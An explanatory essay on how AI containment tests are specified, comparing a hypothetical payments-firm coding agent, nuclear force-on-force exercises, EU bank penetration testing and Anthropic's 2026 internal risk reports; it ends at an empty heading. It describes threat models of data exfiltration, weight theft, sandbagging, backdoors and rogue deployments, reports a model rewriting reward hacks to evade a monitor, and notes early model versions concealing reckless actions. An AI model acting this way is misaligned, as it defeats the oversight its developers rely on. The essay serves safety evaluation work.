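# Red-teaming an AI control system: how a containment test is specified and what its result supports

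## What a containment test is and what must be settled before it starts

In a containment test, people, AI models or both play the part of a deployed AI model that is assumed to have turned against the organisation using it, and try to cause a defined harm despite the safeguards around that model. AI companies and outside evaluators run these tests because models now work for long periods inside real computer systems, where they can read data, change code and send messages. Nobody can reliably establish beforehand that a model will never misuse that access.

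The attacking side is called the red team. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812 and in which red pieces stood for the enemy. AI developers borrowed the term from computer security and mostly used it more narrowly, for getting a model to produce words or images that it should not. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's external exercises to the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It also quotes a 2023 US executive order that defined AI red teaming as a structured search for flaws, with harmful or discriminatory outputs as the first example. Also in 2023, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed treating the model as the adversary and testing whether the safeguards around it would hold.

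### A coding agent in a payments firm

Suppose a payments firm sets up an AI model as a coding agent, a system that uses tools and takes actions with little human supervision. The agent reads a request ("refunds are rounding wrongly"), searches the firm's code, edits it, runs the tests and submits the change. Its deployment environment is the systems, data, tools and network access it has when in use. In this example, these are the code, a test server, some customer records and a connection to a public library of software.

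The firm's security staff begin with a threat model, a statement of who or what might cause which harm, and by what general route. In theirs, the agent uses the access it has for its ordinary work to copy customer records to a machine outside the firm. The control setup is everything the firm has put in place to stop serious harm of this kind, even if the agent tries to cause it.

Left alone, the agent would almost certainly just fix the refunds, and the firm would learn nothing about the control setup because the agent wouldn't be trying to get past it. So the red team plans the theft itself, or has a model plan it, and tries to carry it out with the agent's own accounts and tools. According to *Landmark new METR report*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the evaluation organisation METR, a tester who spent three weeks inside the AI company Anthropic had instructions to imagine that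 he was an evil version of Claude, the company's model.

A red team that attacks with a model also has to bring out what the model is able to do, through better instructions, better tools, more attempts or further training. This is called elicitation. If it is done carelessly, the attacker will be weak and any safeguard will look effective.

The firm ultimately wants a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It might argue that customer records cannot leave because the agent's accounts cannot reach outside machines, and because a reviewing program would notice, before the copying finished, that an unusual number of records was being read. Either assumption could be false. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends starting a red-team exercise by identifying the assumptions on which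 the safety case rests and looking for counterexamples. If the red team finds one, the developer decides whether the argument still holds without that assumption or whether the safeguard needs repair. DeepMind wrote this procedure for safeguards against human misusers, but it does not depend on the attacker being human.

### How the test differs from other safety tests

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, sorts safety tests by the property they measure. Capability tests measure what a model can do when pushed to its limit, and propensity tests measure what it tends to do by default. Control tests, the review's term for containment tests, show whether the safeguards still work when the model tries to get round them.

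At the payments firm, a capability test would put the agent in a practice network with instructions to extract protected data. A propensity test would give the agent an opportunity to do so during ordinary work and record whether it took it. A misuse test would focus on outsiders, such as customers who send the agent a jailbreak, an input that makes a model act against its training or instructions. A containment test assumes the worst result from the first two. Grey and Segerie describe it as eliciting the greatest capability and the worst tendencies together, then checking whether the safeguards still work. They deliberately exclude human misusers because the adversary they have in mind is the AI.

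The division of labour is easier to see as a product:

chance of harm = (chance that the model makes a serious attempt) × (chance that the attempt succeeds against the control setup)

A containment test sets the first factor to one and studies the second. Its main attraction is that an argument that holds even for a hostile model does not require measuring the first factor. That measurement is very hard, because a model's conduct shifts with the wording of the scenario and may shift again if the model recognises that it is in a test. Grey and Segerie suggest that developers could then write numerical limits, such as a chance below 0.1% that data leaks over the whole life of a deployment. That is a lot to establish with a few weeks' testing, and because such a figure assumes a hostile model, it does not measure how likely the harm is overall. Safeguards that would fail one time in ten against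 a hostile model may still leave little risk if the model is almost certainly benign, but the firm needs other evidence to show that it is.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes similar distinctions. It assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. A containment test addresses opportunity, which is whether attempts could succeed given the safeguards. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

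Means and opportunity are harder to separate than the scheme suggests. Grey and Segerie give three reasons why an attack might fail in a control test: a hard barrier blocked it, a detection system caught it, or the attacker lacked the skill to carry it out. Only the first two are evidence about the safeguards. A failure from lack of skill reflects the current model's ability, so the result may not hold for the next model the firm buys. A useful test record therefore gives the reason for each failed attempt as well as the number of failures.

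The object under test also differs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while sending data out through one of its tools. This agent would pass a test for harmful text but fail a test for harmful action. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teaming for concentrating on the model and neglecting the larger system around it. A containment test has to cover that system, because most of what it examines (permissions, logs, reviewers, network rules) lies outside the model.

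### The kinds of safeguard

Most control setups draw on the same measures, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly all of them. Limits on access determine which files, accounts and tools the agent can reach, ideally only those the task needs and only for as long as it needs them. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment intended to keep the agent's actions away from outside systems. A monitor is a person or program that reviews the agent's actions, during or after the work, and raises alarms. Blocking measures stop a particular action before it takes effect, for example by rejecting a forbidden command. Human approval holds an action, usually an irreversible one, until a responsible person agrees to it. Shutdown ends the agent's run and withdraws its accounts.

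These measures differ most in when they act. A monitor that reads the previous day's logs can catch sabotaged code before the firm releases it, but it cannot recover customer records that have already been copied out of the firm's systems. Under the firm's threat model, a late alarm is therefore of little use unless something else has slowed the copying.

Firms usually combine several measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, defines this strategy, defence in depth, as multiple layers of independent safeguards, so that others remain if one fails. Independence is the hardest part of this definition to meet. If the monitor and the blocking program both depend on the same log, an error in the log disables both, so the firm effectively has one layer instead of two.

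### The test settings

The test settings are the choices fixed before a test: the environment, the safeguards in scope, the red team's permissions and what counts as failure. Banks and nuclear plants settle such terms before an attack exercise, but AI has no common practice yet. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including the participants' expertise, the rules of conduct and the scoring method. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

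For a containment test, eight settings matter most. The payments firm might write them down like this:

| Setting | The firm's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Environment and date | A copy of the agent's working environment as of 2 March, with invented customer records |
| Safeguards in scope | Access limits, sandbox, monitor and human approval |
| What the red team knows | Full documentation of every safeguard |
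| Model it uses | The deployed model, directed by human planners |
| Time and budget | Two people for fifteen working days, with a fixed sum for running the model |
| Retries | Unlimited, and the red team learns which attempts the monitor flagged |
| What counts as failure | One hundred invented records reach a machine outside the test network |
| Who judges | Two engineers who belong to neither side, working from the logs |

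Most of these choices help or hinder the red team, and the more help it gets, the more convincing a pass is and the less convincing a breach is. If two people with full documentation fail to breach the safeguards in three weeks, the safeguards have probably withstood a stronger attack than the agent could mount. If they succeed, the firm knows of a weakness but still has to ask whether the agent could have found it. Statisticians express the weight of a result as a likelihood ratio, which here is how much more probable the result is if the safeguards are sound than if they are weak. If a test is so gentle that even weak safeguards nearly always pass it, a pass has a ratio close to one and is little evidence that the safeguards are sound.

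The test environment is the setting that is easiest to mismatch with deployment by accident. The red team usually works on a copy of the company's network and can only try the escape routes that exist in that copy. Real networks accumulate forgotten accounts and partly retired servers. If the copy leaves these out, a pass applies only to the copy. If the copy gives the agent wider access than it has in deployment, the red team may escape by a route that doesn't exist there. Attacking the live system would remove the mismatch, but it would risk causing the harm that the test is about.

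The copy also needs a date. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of how deployment rules affect groups of AI agents, proposes redoing the safety case after any change to the model, its prompt, its resources or the rule. On this view, a new deployment can reuse the test procedure but needs its own numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that a system can pass at installation and fail after the next model upgrade. METR limited its verdict on the four companies to the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and expected the situation to worsen substantially in the months after. The payments firm could repeat the test at every change, which costs more but keeps the result current, or test once a year and accept that for much of the year the result describes a system it no longer runs.

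The choice of which safeguards are in scope determines what a breach shows. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October it reported a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. The testers found new weaknesses both times. A weakness in a monitor is serious, but it does not establish that an attacker could also have got past the other safeguards. Testing all the safeguards together answers that larger question, but makes it harder to tell which one stopped an attack. If human approval is one of the safeguards, reviewers who know that a test is under way read more carefully than usual, so a pass depends on care that will not last after the test.

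The red-team permissions specify what the red team knows, what it may use, change and retry, and for how long. Grey and Segerie list complete information about the safeguards as one of the advantages that let human testers stand in for a very capable model. Withholding that information is more realistic if the agent would know little about the safeguards. But a coding agent may well have read the monitor's source code while working, and a pass that depends on secrecy no longer holds once the agent learns how the safeguards work.

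The wording of the red team's instructions affects the outcome. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had the same AI attacker follow each version against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined. The examples and definitions came with the original sets and the researchers did not assign them separately, so other differences between the sets may explain part of the gaps. The attacks also sought harmful text, so the percentages would not carry over to a test where the attacker tries to steal records, but readers need the red team's instructions to interpret the result of either kind of test.

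The general rule applies most directly to the choice of attacking model. A red team that uses an old model, or one that keeps refusing to take part, tests the safeguards against an opponent weaker than the agent. When Feffer and colleagues replaced their attacker with a stronger commercial model and kept the defending models the same, success rates rose in all cases. Using an attacker stronger than the deployed model makes the test more conservative, and a breach then gives early warning about the next upgrade. This option is unavailable when the deployed model is already the most capable one. Grey and Segerie concede that the method fails for a model that can devise attacks beyond human understanding, because no red team could imitate it.

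Time and budget limit how thoroughly testers can look for weaknesses. Grey and Segerie note that when the American and British AI safety institutes evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because time and access had been limited. The findings of a short containment test should be called preliminary too. Grey and Segerie also argue that human testers have an advantage because they can refine a plan over weeks, while a model may have to act on the spot. That argument was stronger when models answered one question at a time. An agent that works for days, keeps notes and runs in hundreds of copies has more opportunity to prepare, so fifteen working days give human testers less of an advantage over it.

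Letting the red team retry with feedback can make a containment test less realistic. If the firm would shut the agent down after one flagged attempt, the agent gets only one try in deployment. A red team that learns what the monitor flagged, adjusts and gets through on its fortieth try has shown that a gap exists, but the first thirty-nine results show that the agent would probably have been caught before finding it. A test without retries is closer to deployment but may miss the gap. Either choice is defensible if the firm reports the number of tries and the counting rule alongside the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the red team reached its goal. The counting rule matters because the same attempts can produce very different rates under different rules.

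The definition of failure needs the most care in drafting. The payments firm's definition covers a hundred records on an outside machine, but not ninety-nine, or a hundred that get out and trigger an alarm ten minutes later, unless the firm decides beforehand that those count. A lower threshold produces more breaches, each less alarming, while a higher one produces fewer but leaves near misses unrecorded. The definition also limits what a pass can cover. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that nobody was asked to look for. For example, this test would not show whether the agent could also plant a fault in the refund code.

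Someone must then decide whether a given attempt met the definition. Members of the red team have a reason to see success, and the staff who built the safeguards have a reason not to. One option is to use an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company under agreed terms of access. Automated judging is cheaper and more consistent, but its results depend on how it is set up. Feffer and colleagues had a model score each response on a ten-point scale and counted six or more as a successful attack, so a cut-off of seven could have lowered their success rates but not raised them. Deciding whether code was sabotaged requires some judgement, because an error may be deliberate or careless. Counting records on an outside machine requires almost none, which is a good reason to define failure by that count when the threat model allows it.

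## How banks and nuclear plants fix the terms of an attack exercise

US nuclear plants have faced mock attacks under federal supervision since 1991, and since 2018 European banks have had a common framework for letting testers attack their live computer systems. In both industries, a public authority either sets the main terms of the exercise or has to approve them. The rules are detailed enough to show which terms people dispute.

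### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses US nuclear plants, writes one threat model for all of them instead of leaving it to each plant's owner. It calls this model the design basis threat. The version in force in July 2026 is in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. It describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, know which equipment to destroy, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. They may come by land or water, use a vehicle bomb, and have help from someone inside the plant. The design basis threat also includes a cyber attack.

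The public text leaves out the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs. Those details are in restricted documents that the NRC shares with plant owners. When the NRC revised the threat in 2007, critics objected that it could now change the real requirements in secret. *Design Basis Threat*, the NRC's notice explaining the revision, states that the public text contains every legal requirement and the restricted documents only give guidance on meeting them.

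To decide how strong the attackers should be, the NRC analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks and studied training manuals for armed assaults. It included tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for. It did not aim for a worst case, reasoning that there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. It also set an upper limit, so the design basis threat is the largest attacker that the NRC judges a private guard force can reasonably defend against.

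That ceiling excludes attacks from the air. About 820 of the 919 public comments asked the NRC to consider steel barriers or similar protection against aircraft. The NRC declined to add aircraft to the threat because active defence against them requires military weapons that private guards cannot have. It left that defence to other parts of the government and told plants to prepare to limit the damage. A plant can therefore fully meet its design basis threat without any active defence against attacks like the hijackings of 11 September 2001, which prompted the revision. Some commenters suspected that the ceiling was really based on cost, which the law does not let the NRC consider when it decides how much protection is adequate. The NRC denied this.

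Even a short phrase in the description of the threat can cause a dispute. The notice described an attacking force that could operate as "one or more teams", and critics objected that a plant might read this as permission to prepare for only one team. The NRC rejected the objection, but the regulation now lists each case separately, including one group at one entry point and several groups at several entry points.

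### Force-on-force exercises

The NRC tests plants against this threat with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock team attacks the plant and its guards try to stop them. A 2005 law requires the agency to conduct these exercises at least every three years and to simulate the design basis threat as fully as practicable. Before September 2001, a plant had one about every eight years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The attackers then were often guards from the same plant or another one, or members of state police teams, and their quality varied.

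Today the attackers belong to two standing teams trained to NRC standards. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one, and the plant operators Entergy and NextEra manage the other. A 2026 background paper by NRC staff describes how the agency limits the conflict of interest in having the industry manage the attackers. The agency keeps the attack team independent of the plant's guards, supplies standard equipment and has its own inspectors write the scenarios. Advisers from the US military's Special Operations Command also assess the attackers' performance, which helps prevent a weak attack from making a defence look strong.

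In a nuclear plant exercise, the attackers and guards fire blanks and use laser equipment to simulate gunfire, and the attackers only simulate destroying plant equipment. The plant's operators know the date in advance, partly for safety and partly because a second set of guards has to protect the site while the first set takes part.

An inspection takes two separate weeks on site. In the first, inspectors tour the plant, study its defence plan, work through attacks in a tabletop exercise and write the scenarios. The attack team then turns these into a detailed plan and rehearses it. During the two-week gap between visits, which will grow to three weeks in 2027, the plant may object that a scenario is unrealistic, lacks detail or goes beyond the design basis threat. The attack takes place in the second week on site, and the inspectors assess both the exercise and the plant's own review of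 it.

For each exercise, the inspectors choose a target set, a group of equipment that the guards must protect to prevent serious damage to the reactor core or sabotage of the spent fuel. The staff paper calls an exercise "ineffective" if the attackers destroy or disable every component in the set. An exercise in which they destroy or disable all but one does not meet that definition, just as the theft of ninety-nine records would not count as a failure in the payments firm's test.

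A third verdict, "indeterminate", covers exercises whose outcome the inspectors cannot reliably judge. This may happen when the controllers make serious mistakes or when the guards win by methods that were not part of the plant's strategy or their training. The NRC does not credit the strategy with an improvised win. AI companies could apply the same rule to attacks that fail by accident, for example because a server was down.

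The exercises have found weaknesses. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. Edwin Lyman, who works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says performance has improved greatly since then but that 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year. The NRC's staff also found that exercises still expose weaknesses that are hard to see in written security plans.

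The three-year cycle that began in January 2026 gives each plant one exercise run by the NRC and one that the plant runs while the NRC observes. In February the staff asked for two NRC exercises in a single visit because, as the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) explains, a single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. In April the commissioners kept the number at one. Under their decision memo, *Staff Requirements* (2026), the NRC will stop running exercises after the current cycle and will only observe one that the plant runs.

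Lyman calls this change legally dubious and argues that it gives plants too many ways to tilt the exercise in their favour. The staff's background paper supports part of this concern. It says that the plants' own exercises, which the NRC observes, lack the independent attack team, the standard equipment and the NRC-written scenarios. The commissioners told the staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the NRC's equipment and attack teams, and to present a transition plan by June 2028.

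They also approved a staff proposal to stop labeling outcomes "effective" or "ineffective". The staff had argued that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and led to disputes over scenarios. Plants may become more open about their weaknesses, but the annual report to Congress would no longer contain formal outcomes, so outsiders would find it much harder to calculate a failure rate like Lyman's.

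In June the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed a further change, replacing many detailed security rules with performance goals and giving plants more freedom in how to meet them. Regulators would then depend more on tests of actual performance, just as the NRC is handing plants the job of running its most realistic test.

### Threat-led tests at European banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires selected banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system, whereas a threat-led test imitates a targeted attack on the whole firm, including its staff and procedures. The attacker is modelled on criminals or states that might target that firm.

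The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks developed. Only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU (ECB, 2025). The standards, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), follow the framework closely, so banks can still use it as a handbook.

The bank first chooses which of its critical functions to test. It considers each function's importance to the bank and to the financial system, as well as its symbolic or political status. The authority in charge of the test validates the main documents, which makes it harder for the bank to leave out a function it expects to defend badly.

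An outside intelligence firm then spends about four weeks building a threat model specific to the bank, covering where it is exposed, who is likely to attack it and how. The testers, the authority and the bank's organisers comment on a draft of the firm's report, and the testers base their attack plan on the final version. The bank may use its own staff as testers, but it must hire outside testers for every third test, and the intelligence firm must always be external.

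The staff who defend the bank do not know that a test is under way, because the European Commission does not want them to be more alert than usual. Only a control team inside the bank, which the Commission wants to be as small as possible, knows about the test and manages it. Nuclear plants have to tell their guards about a mock attack, even though this makes them more alert, because guards who mistook it for a real one might fire live ammunition.

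The testers attack the bank's live systems instead of a copy. They could crash a critical system or expose customers' data, so the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets strict requirements for the testers' skills and for managing the risks. The attack phase should last at least twelve weeks, four times as long as METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring.

If a red team gets stuck, the control team can, with the authority's agreement, give it what the rules call a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets it move on to the next stage. For example, testers who have failed for six weeks to get past a bank's outer defences might receive an ordinary employee's account and spend the remaining time on the internal systems. Without this help, the systems behind a strong outer defence would go untested. If the test report lists each leg-up, readers can tell which results the testers achieved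 on their own.

If the defenders catch the testers and the test cannot otherwise continue, the rules allow both sides to work together. In one form of this collaboration, "catch-and-release", the testers carry on after being detected. This resembles the unlimited retries in the payments firm's test, except that the bank's testers must first exhaust the other options.

Afterwards both sides write reports and replay the attack step by step. They also discuss other ways it could have gone, and may use the live systems to try scenarios that the testers did not complete. The framework states that the test does not result in a "pass or fail". The authority can attest that the bank carried out the test according to the rules, which is a much weaker claim than saying the bank would withstand an attack. To use such a test in a safety case, an AI company would have to add its own criterion for success.

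### How strong should the attacker be?

The NRC limits the attacker to what private guards can handle, and the banks' testers imitate likely opponents, so neither industry uses the strongest attacker that testers could assemble. In AI safety, Grey and Segerie lean towards the strongest possible red team in their account of control tests. A 2025 proposal would instead match the red team's permissions to the measured abilities of the deployed model.

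The best argument for a very strong red team is that passing the test also covers every weaker attacker, so nobody has to estimate exactly how strong the real one is. Such estimates can be badly wrong. After September 2001, the NRC decided that the attacking force it required plants to be able to stop was too small, and increased it.

The organisation under test also has an interest in a low estimate of the threat. The NRC's staff plan to cap the number of threat attributes that one exercise can combine, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. The NRC paper acknowledges that this could create a "perception" that exercises do not test the full threat. It would be more than a perception if the cap left out part of the threat, because the exercise would not test that part. Finally, testers work under limits that real attackers ignore, such as a deadline and the law, and giving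 testers extra help can compensate for these.

The case for matching the red team to the expected attacker starts from the NRC's observation that people can always imagine a worse attack. Someone has to stop adding advantages, and evidence about real attackers at least gives a reason for where to stop. A red team strong enough to beat any safeguard would succeed against good and bad ones alike, so its success can't be used to judge them. The organisation may also spend money on defences against an attacker that doesn't exist. The payments firm might restrict the coding agent's access so much that the agent can no longer fix refunds.

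To illustrate what each side gains, suppose sound safeguards hold against a matched red team 90% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time. Against a much stronger team, suppose sound safeguards hold 40% of the time and weak ones 2%.

| Red team | How strongly a pass favours "sound" | How strongly a breach favours "weak" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to the expected attacker | 90 / 30 = 3 | 70 / 10 = 7 |
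| Much stronger | 40 / 2 = 20 | 98 / 60 ≈ 1.6 |

With these likelihood ratios, a pass against the stronger team is far better evidence than a pass against the matched one, but a breach by the stronger team provides very little evidence.

A firm can get some of both by starting with a strong red team. If that team fails, the firm can stop there. If it succeeds, the firm can repeat the attack with fewer advantages, first without the documentation and then with less time, to find out whether the deployed agent could have managed it. This costs more than a single test. Testers who already know the weakness cannot unlearn it, so the repeat attacks work best when a fresh team or a model runs them.

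The NRC's ceiling fits neither position, because it depends on the defenders' strength as well as the threat. The ceiling is tolerable for nuclear plants because the government accepts responsibility for attacks above it. An AI company has no such backup when its own agent is too capable for its safeguards, so it would have to reduce the agent's access or not deploy it.

AI companies have not yet agreed on a specification of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do next, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Specifications for top-tier red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities. The paper calls for standards and methods for rigorous, "adversary-calibrated" red teaming that covers AI systems and their supporting infrastructure.

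The word "calibrated" suggests a red team matched to a particular adversary, and such a team could be strong. The paper also warns that AI companies face threats from nation-states, and a red team calibrated to a major intelligence service would be about as strong as anyone could assemble. A specification would therefore have to name the adversary. The paper's fifth most cost-effective priority is closer to a containment test. It covers threat models and evaluation tools for cases in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it.

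Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them, including the lead author, work for Irregular, which sells red teaming to AI developers and could profit from such specifications. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, asked independent reviewers to check whether this financial interest had influenced the recommendations. The interest is a reason to have someone other than the sellers of such tests write the specification, though it does not make the request wrong.

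### Where the analogy fails

The NRC could base the size of its attacking force partly on past attacks, because terrorist groups have to recruit, train and equip each member. Copying an AI model takes little effort. If a company runs hundreds of copies of an agent, a hostile model might try hundreds of routes at once, and a weakness that one copy finds may exist wherever the company uses the same safeguards. A containment test therefore has to specify how many copies the red team may run and whether they can share what they learn.

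There is also no long record of attacks by AI models from which to estimate the attacker's strength. But a developer can run the model itself and measure what it does, which no security agency can do with a terrorist group.

The attacker also changes much faster with AI. Both industries test every three years, and the ECB explains that more frequent tests would cost too much. An AI company may release several models in that time. After four weeks of intelligence work and twelve weeks of attack, the tested model might no longer be the company's newest. A company could reuse most of the preparation (the environment, the definition of failure, the list of safeguards) and repeat only the attack for each release, but it would still need to test far more often than banks or nuclear plants do.

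The AI attacker may already be part of the defence, and this is the hardest difference to design around. The design basis threat includes help from an insider, and the NRC requires background checks on plant employees, but most of the plant's guards are assumed to be loyal. At an AI company, the same model might write code for the monitor, sort its alarms and help the security staff plan their work. If that model is the suspected attacker, all of these safeguards may fail together.

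Secrecy also becomes harder. A bank can hide a test from its defenders by telling only a few people, but the payments firm's agent might find the test plan in a shared folder or notice the invented customer records in the code it is editing. To keep the test secret from the agent, the firm would have to plan it outside every system the agent can read.

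## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports on models used inside the company

Anthropic wrote its own account of what its models might do to the company and what would stop them, whereas a nuclear regulator or a central bank has a say in the terms of an attack exercise. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made the first attempt in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models then in use would, by acting on their own, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk again, this time for far more capable models that its own staff were using heavily.

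### The deployment in April 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, dated 7 April 2026, covers Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. Staff used it for research, model training, security work and building safeguards, and a person did not always follow its work closely. It often worked as an autonomous agent on tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, and some of that work used the company's computing resources. It could not manage access permissions, although staff occasionally gave it fairly sensitive access. A small group of outside customers also had the model, but Anthropic considered their use too limited to include in the report.

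Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions the company had listed, and that limited access alone could not rule out any of them. It also assumed that the model might have the skill for all of them, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Under these assumptions, the safety argument rests only on the model's intentions and the safeguards.

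The threat model describes an AI model that uses powerful access inside an organisation to exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Honest mistakes and human misuse are out of scope, but unintended harm by the model is in scope if it follows from conduct that Anthropic would plainly not want.

Anthropic then names six pathways to harm. In two, the model would undermine safety research, either by deliberately doing much of the work slightly badly (sandbagging) or by sabotaging a few important experiments. In two others, it would help later models by planting backdoors (hidden weaknesses in code) or by corrupting training data. In the last two, it would escape oversight, either by copying its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside computer and running there, or by setting up an unmonitored copy of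 itself inside the company.

These pathways would need very different tests. Sandbagging consists of simple actions, but the model would have to repeat them very often to do much damage. Copying the weights would take a few highly suspicious steps. A three-week red-team exercise can imitate the theft fairly well, but not thousands of pieces of slightly worse research. Failure is also harder to define here than at the payments firm, which can count stolen records. Anthropic gives priority to cases that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half, and a judge could not tell from a log whether a case meets that threshold.

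### Attempt and success

Anthropic separately assesses the two factors in the chance of harm: whether the model would attempt harm, which Anthropic calls "alignment", and whether the attempt would succeed, which it calls "monitoring and security".

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model ever makes a serious attempt to copy its weights, and a 10% chance that such an attempt would succeed. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic expresses its own estimates in words.) The overall chance of theft is 1% × 10% = 0.1%. A containment test sets the chance of an attempt to 100%, so its result would be 10%, a hundred times the overall risk.

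Anthropic's evidence on the first question came from training records, experience with earlier models, a pre-release audit of the model's behaviour and a period of pilot use by its own staff. The great advantage of pilot use is that the work is real, so the model cannot behave well merely because it has recognised a test. The disadvantage is that the company has to deploy the model to find out whether deploying it is safe. Anthropic admitted that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally.

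During that period, early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, seemed to cover them up. Anthropic found, through monitoring, such dishonesty or concealment in fewer than two in a million of the model's responses. The company saw no sign of a hidden goal behind it and had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six pathways.

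One reason not to be more confident is an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code and then audited the model. The audit missed the problem, though audits had succeeded in three earlier exercises of this kind. The company's monitors did catch the model's harmful behaviour, which is a good reason not to rely on the audit alone.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and probably the riskiest it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous mountains. The comparison is fair because a model that misbehaves half as often per task is no safer overall if the company gives it three times as many tasks and more access.

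### Reviewing afterwards and blocking beforehand

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into two groups. The first reviews the model's work after it is done. Automated monitors read records of what the model did and pass the most worrying cases to researchers, and employees notice odd results or find bad code later. The second group prevents actions from taking effect. It includes access controls, a second person's approval for sensitive requests, limits on outgoing data, sandboxes, and code review before changes enter a shared codebase.

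Even a low detection rate may be enough for harm that the company can undo. If the model sabotages twenty experiments and a monitor catches one, researchers can search for the other nineteen and repeat them. But Anthropic could not get stolen weights back, just as the payments firm could not get back its customer records, and Anthropic accepts that later review is the wrong defence against such harm.

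But Anthropic had not designed its blocking measures for the six pathways. Much of its security programme is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. Anthropic does not claim that the programme stops sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request it. An AI agent with sensitive internal access resembles such an insider. Anthropic had also not tested the sandboxes and blocking programs around its most autonomous internal agents against the six pathways, so most of its measurements concern the monitors.

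### How Anthropic measured its monitors

Anthropic measured how often the monitors flag misbehavior by running them on transcripts of it. Some came from models that researchers had trained to misbehave, and others from models told to carry out a hidden task alongside their assigned one. The company also used invented transcripts, real incidents and attacks by human red-teamers.

Anthropic revised one of its main monitors during the deployment. Between the two versions, the share of invented transcripts flagged rose from 92% to 100%. On 69 recordings in which Mythos Preview had completed a hidden task, it rose from 70% to 93%. The monitor also flagged more ordinary internal work, 1% instead of 0.3%.

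Suppose one record in a million shows a real attack. In a million records, the later monitor would probably flag the attack, but that last figure means it would also flag about 10,000 others, nearly all harmless. Researchers read about fifty cases a week, so further filtering has to remove almost all the flagged records without removing the attack. Anthropic checked this stage by slipping five red-team recordings into a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five trials, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The company did not have a red team attack the whole chain, from the first flag to the human reader.

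A separate experiment shows how much a result can depend on what the red team is allowed to do. Anthropic also monitors training for reward hacks, which are ways for a model to earn a high score without doing the task properly. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite recordings of reward hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to notice them. When the model had one attempt at each, none of the rewritten hacks fell below the level at which Anthropic would have treated them as a severe problem. When it could make up to fifty edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded with about 40% of them. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor. That is reasonable, but readers would judge the monitor very differently if the report gave only one of the two results.

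The human test of the monitors raises the same issue. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), its researcher at Anthropic got past the monitors with modest effort, but current models would find this very hard because the monitors would catch them planning it.

### When one mistake raises both numbers

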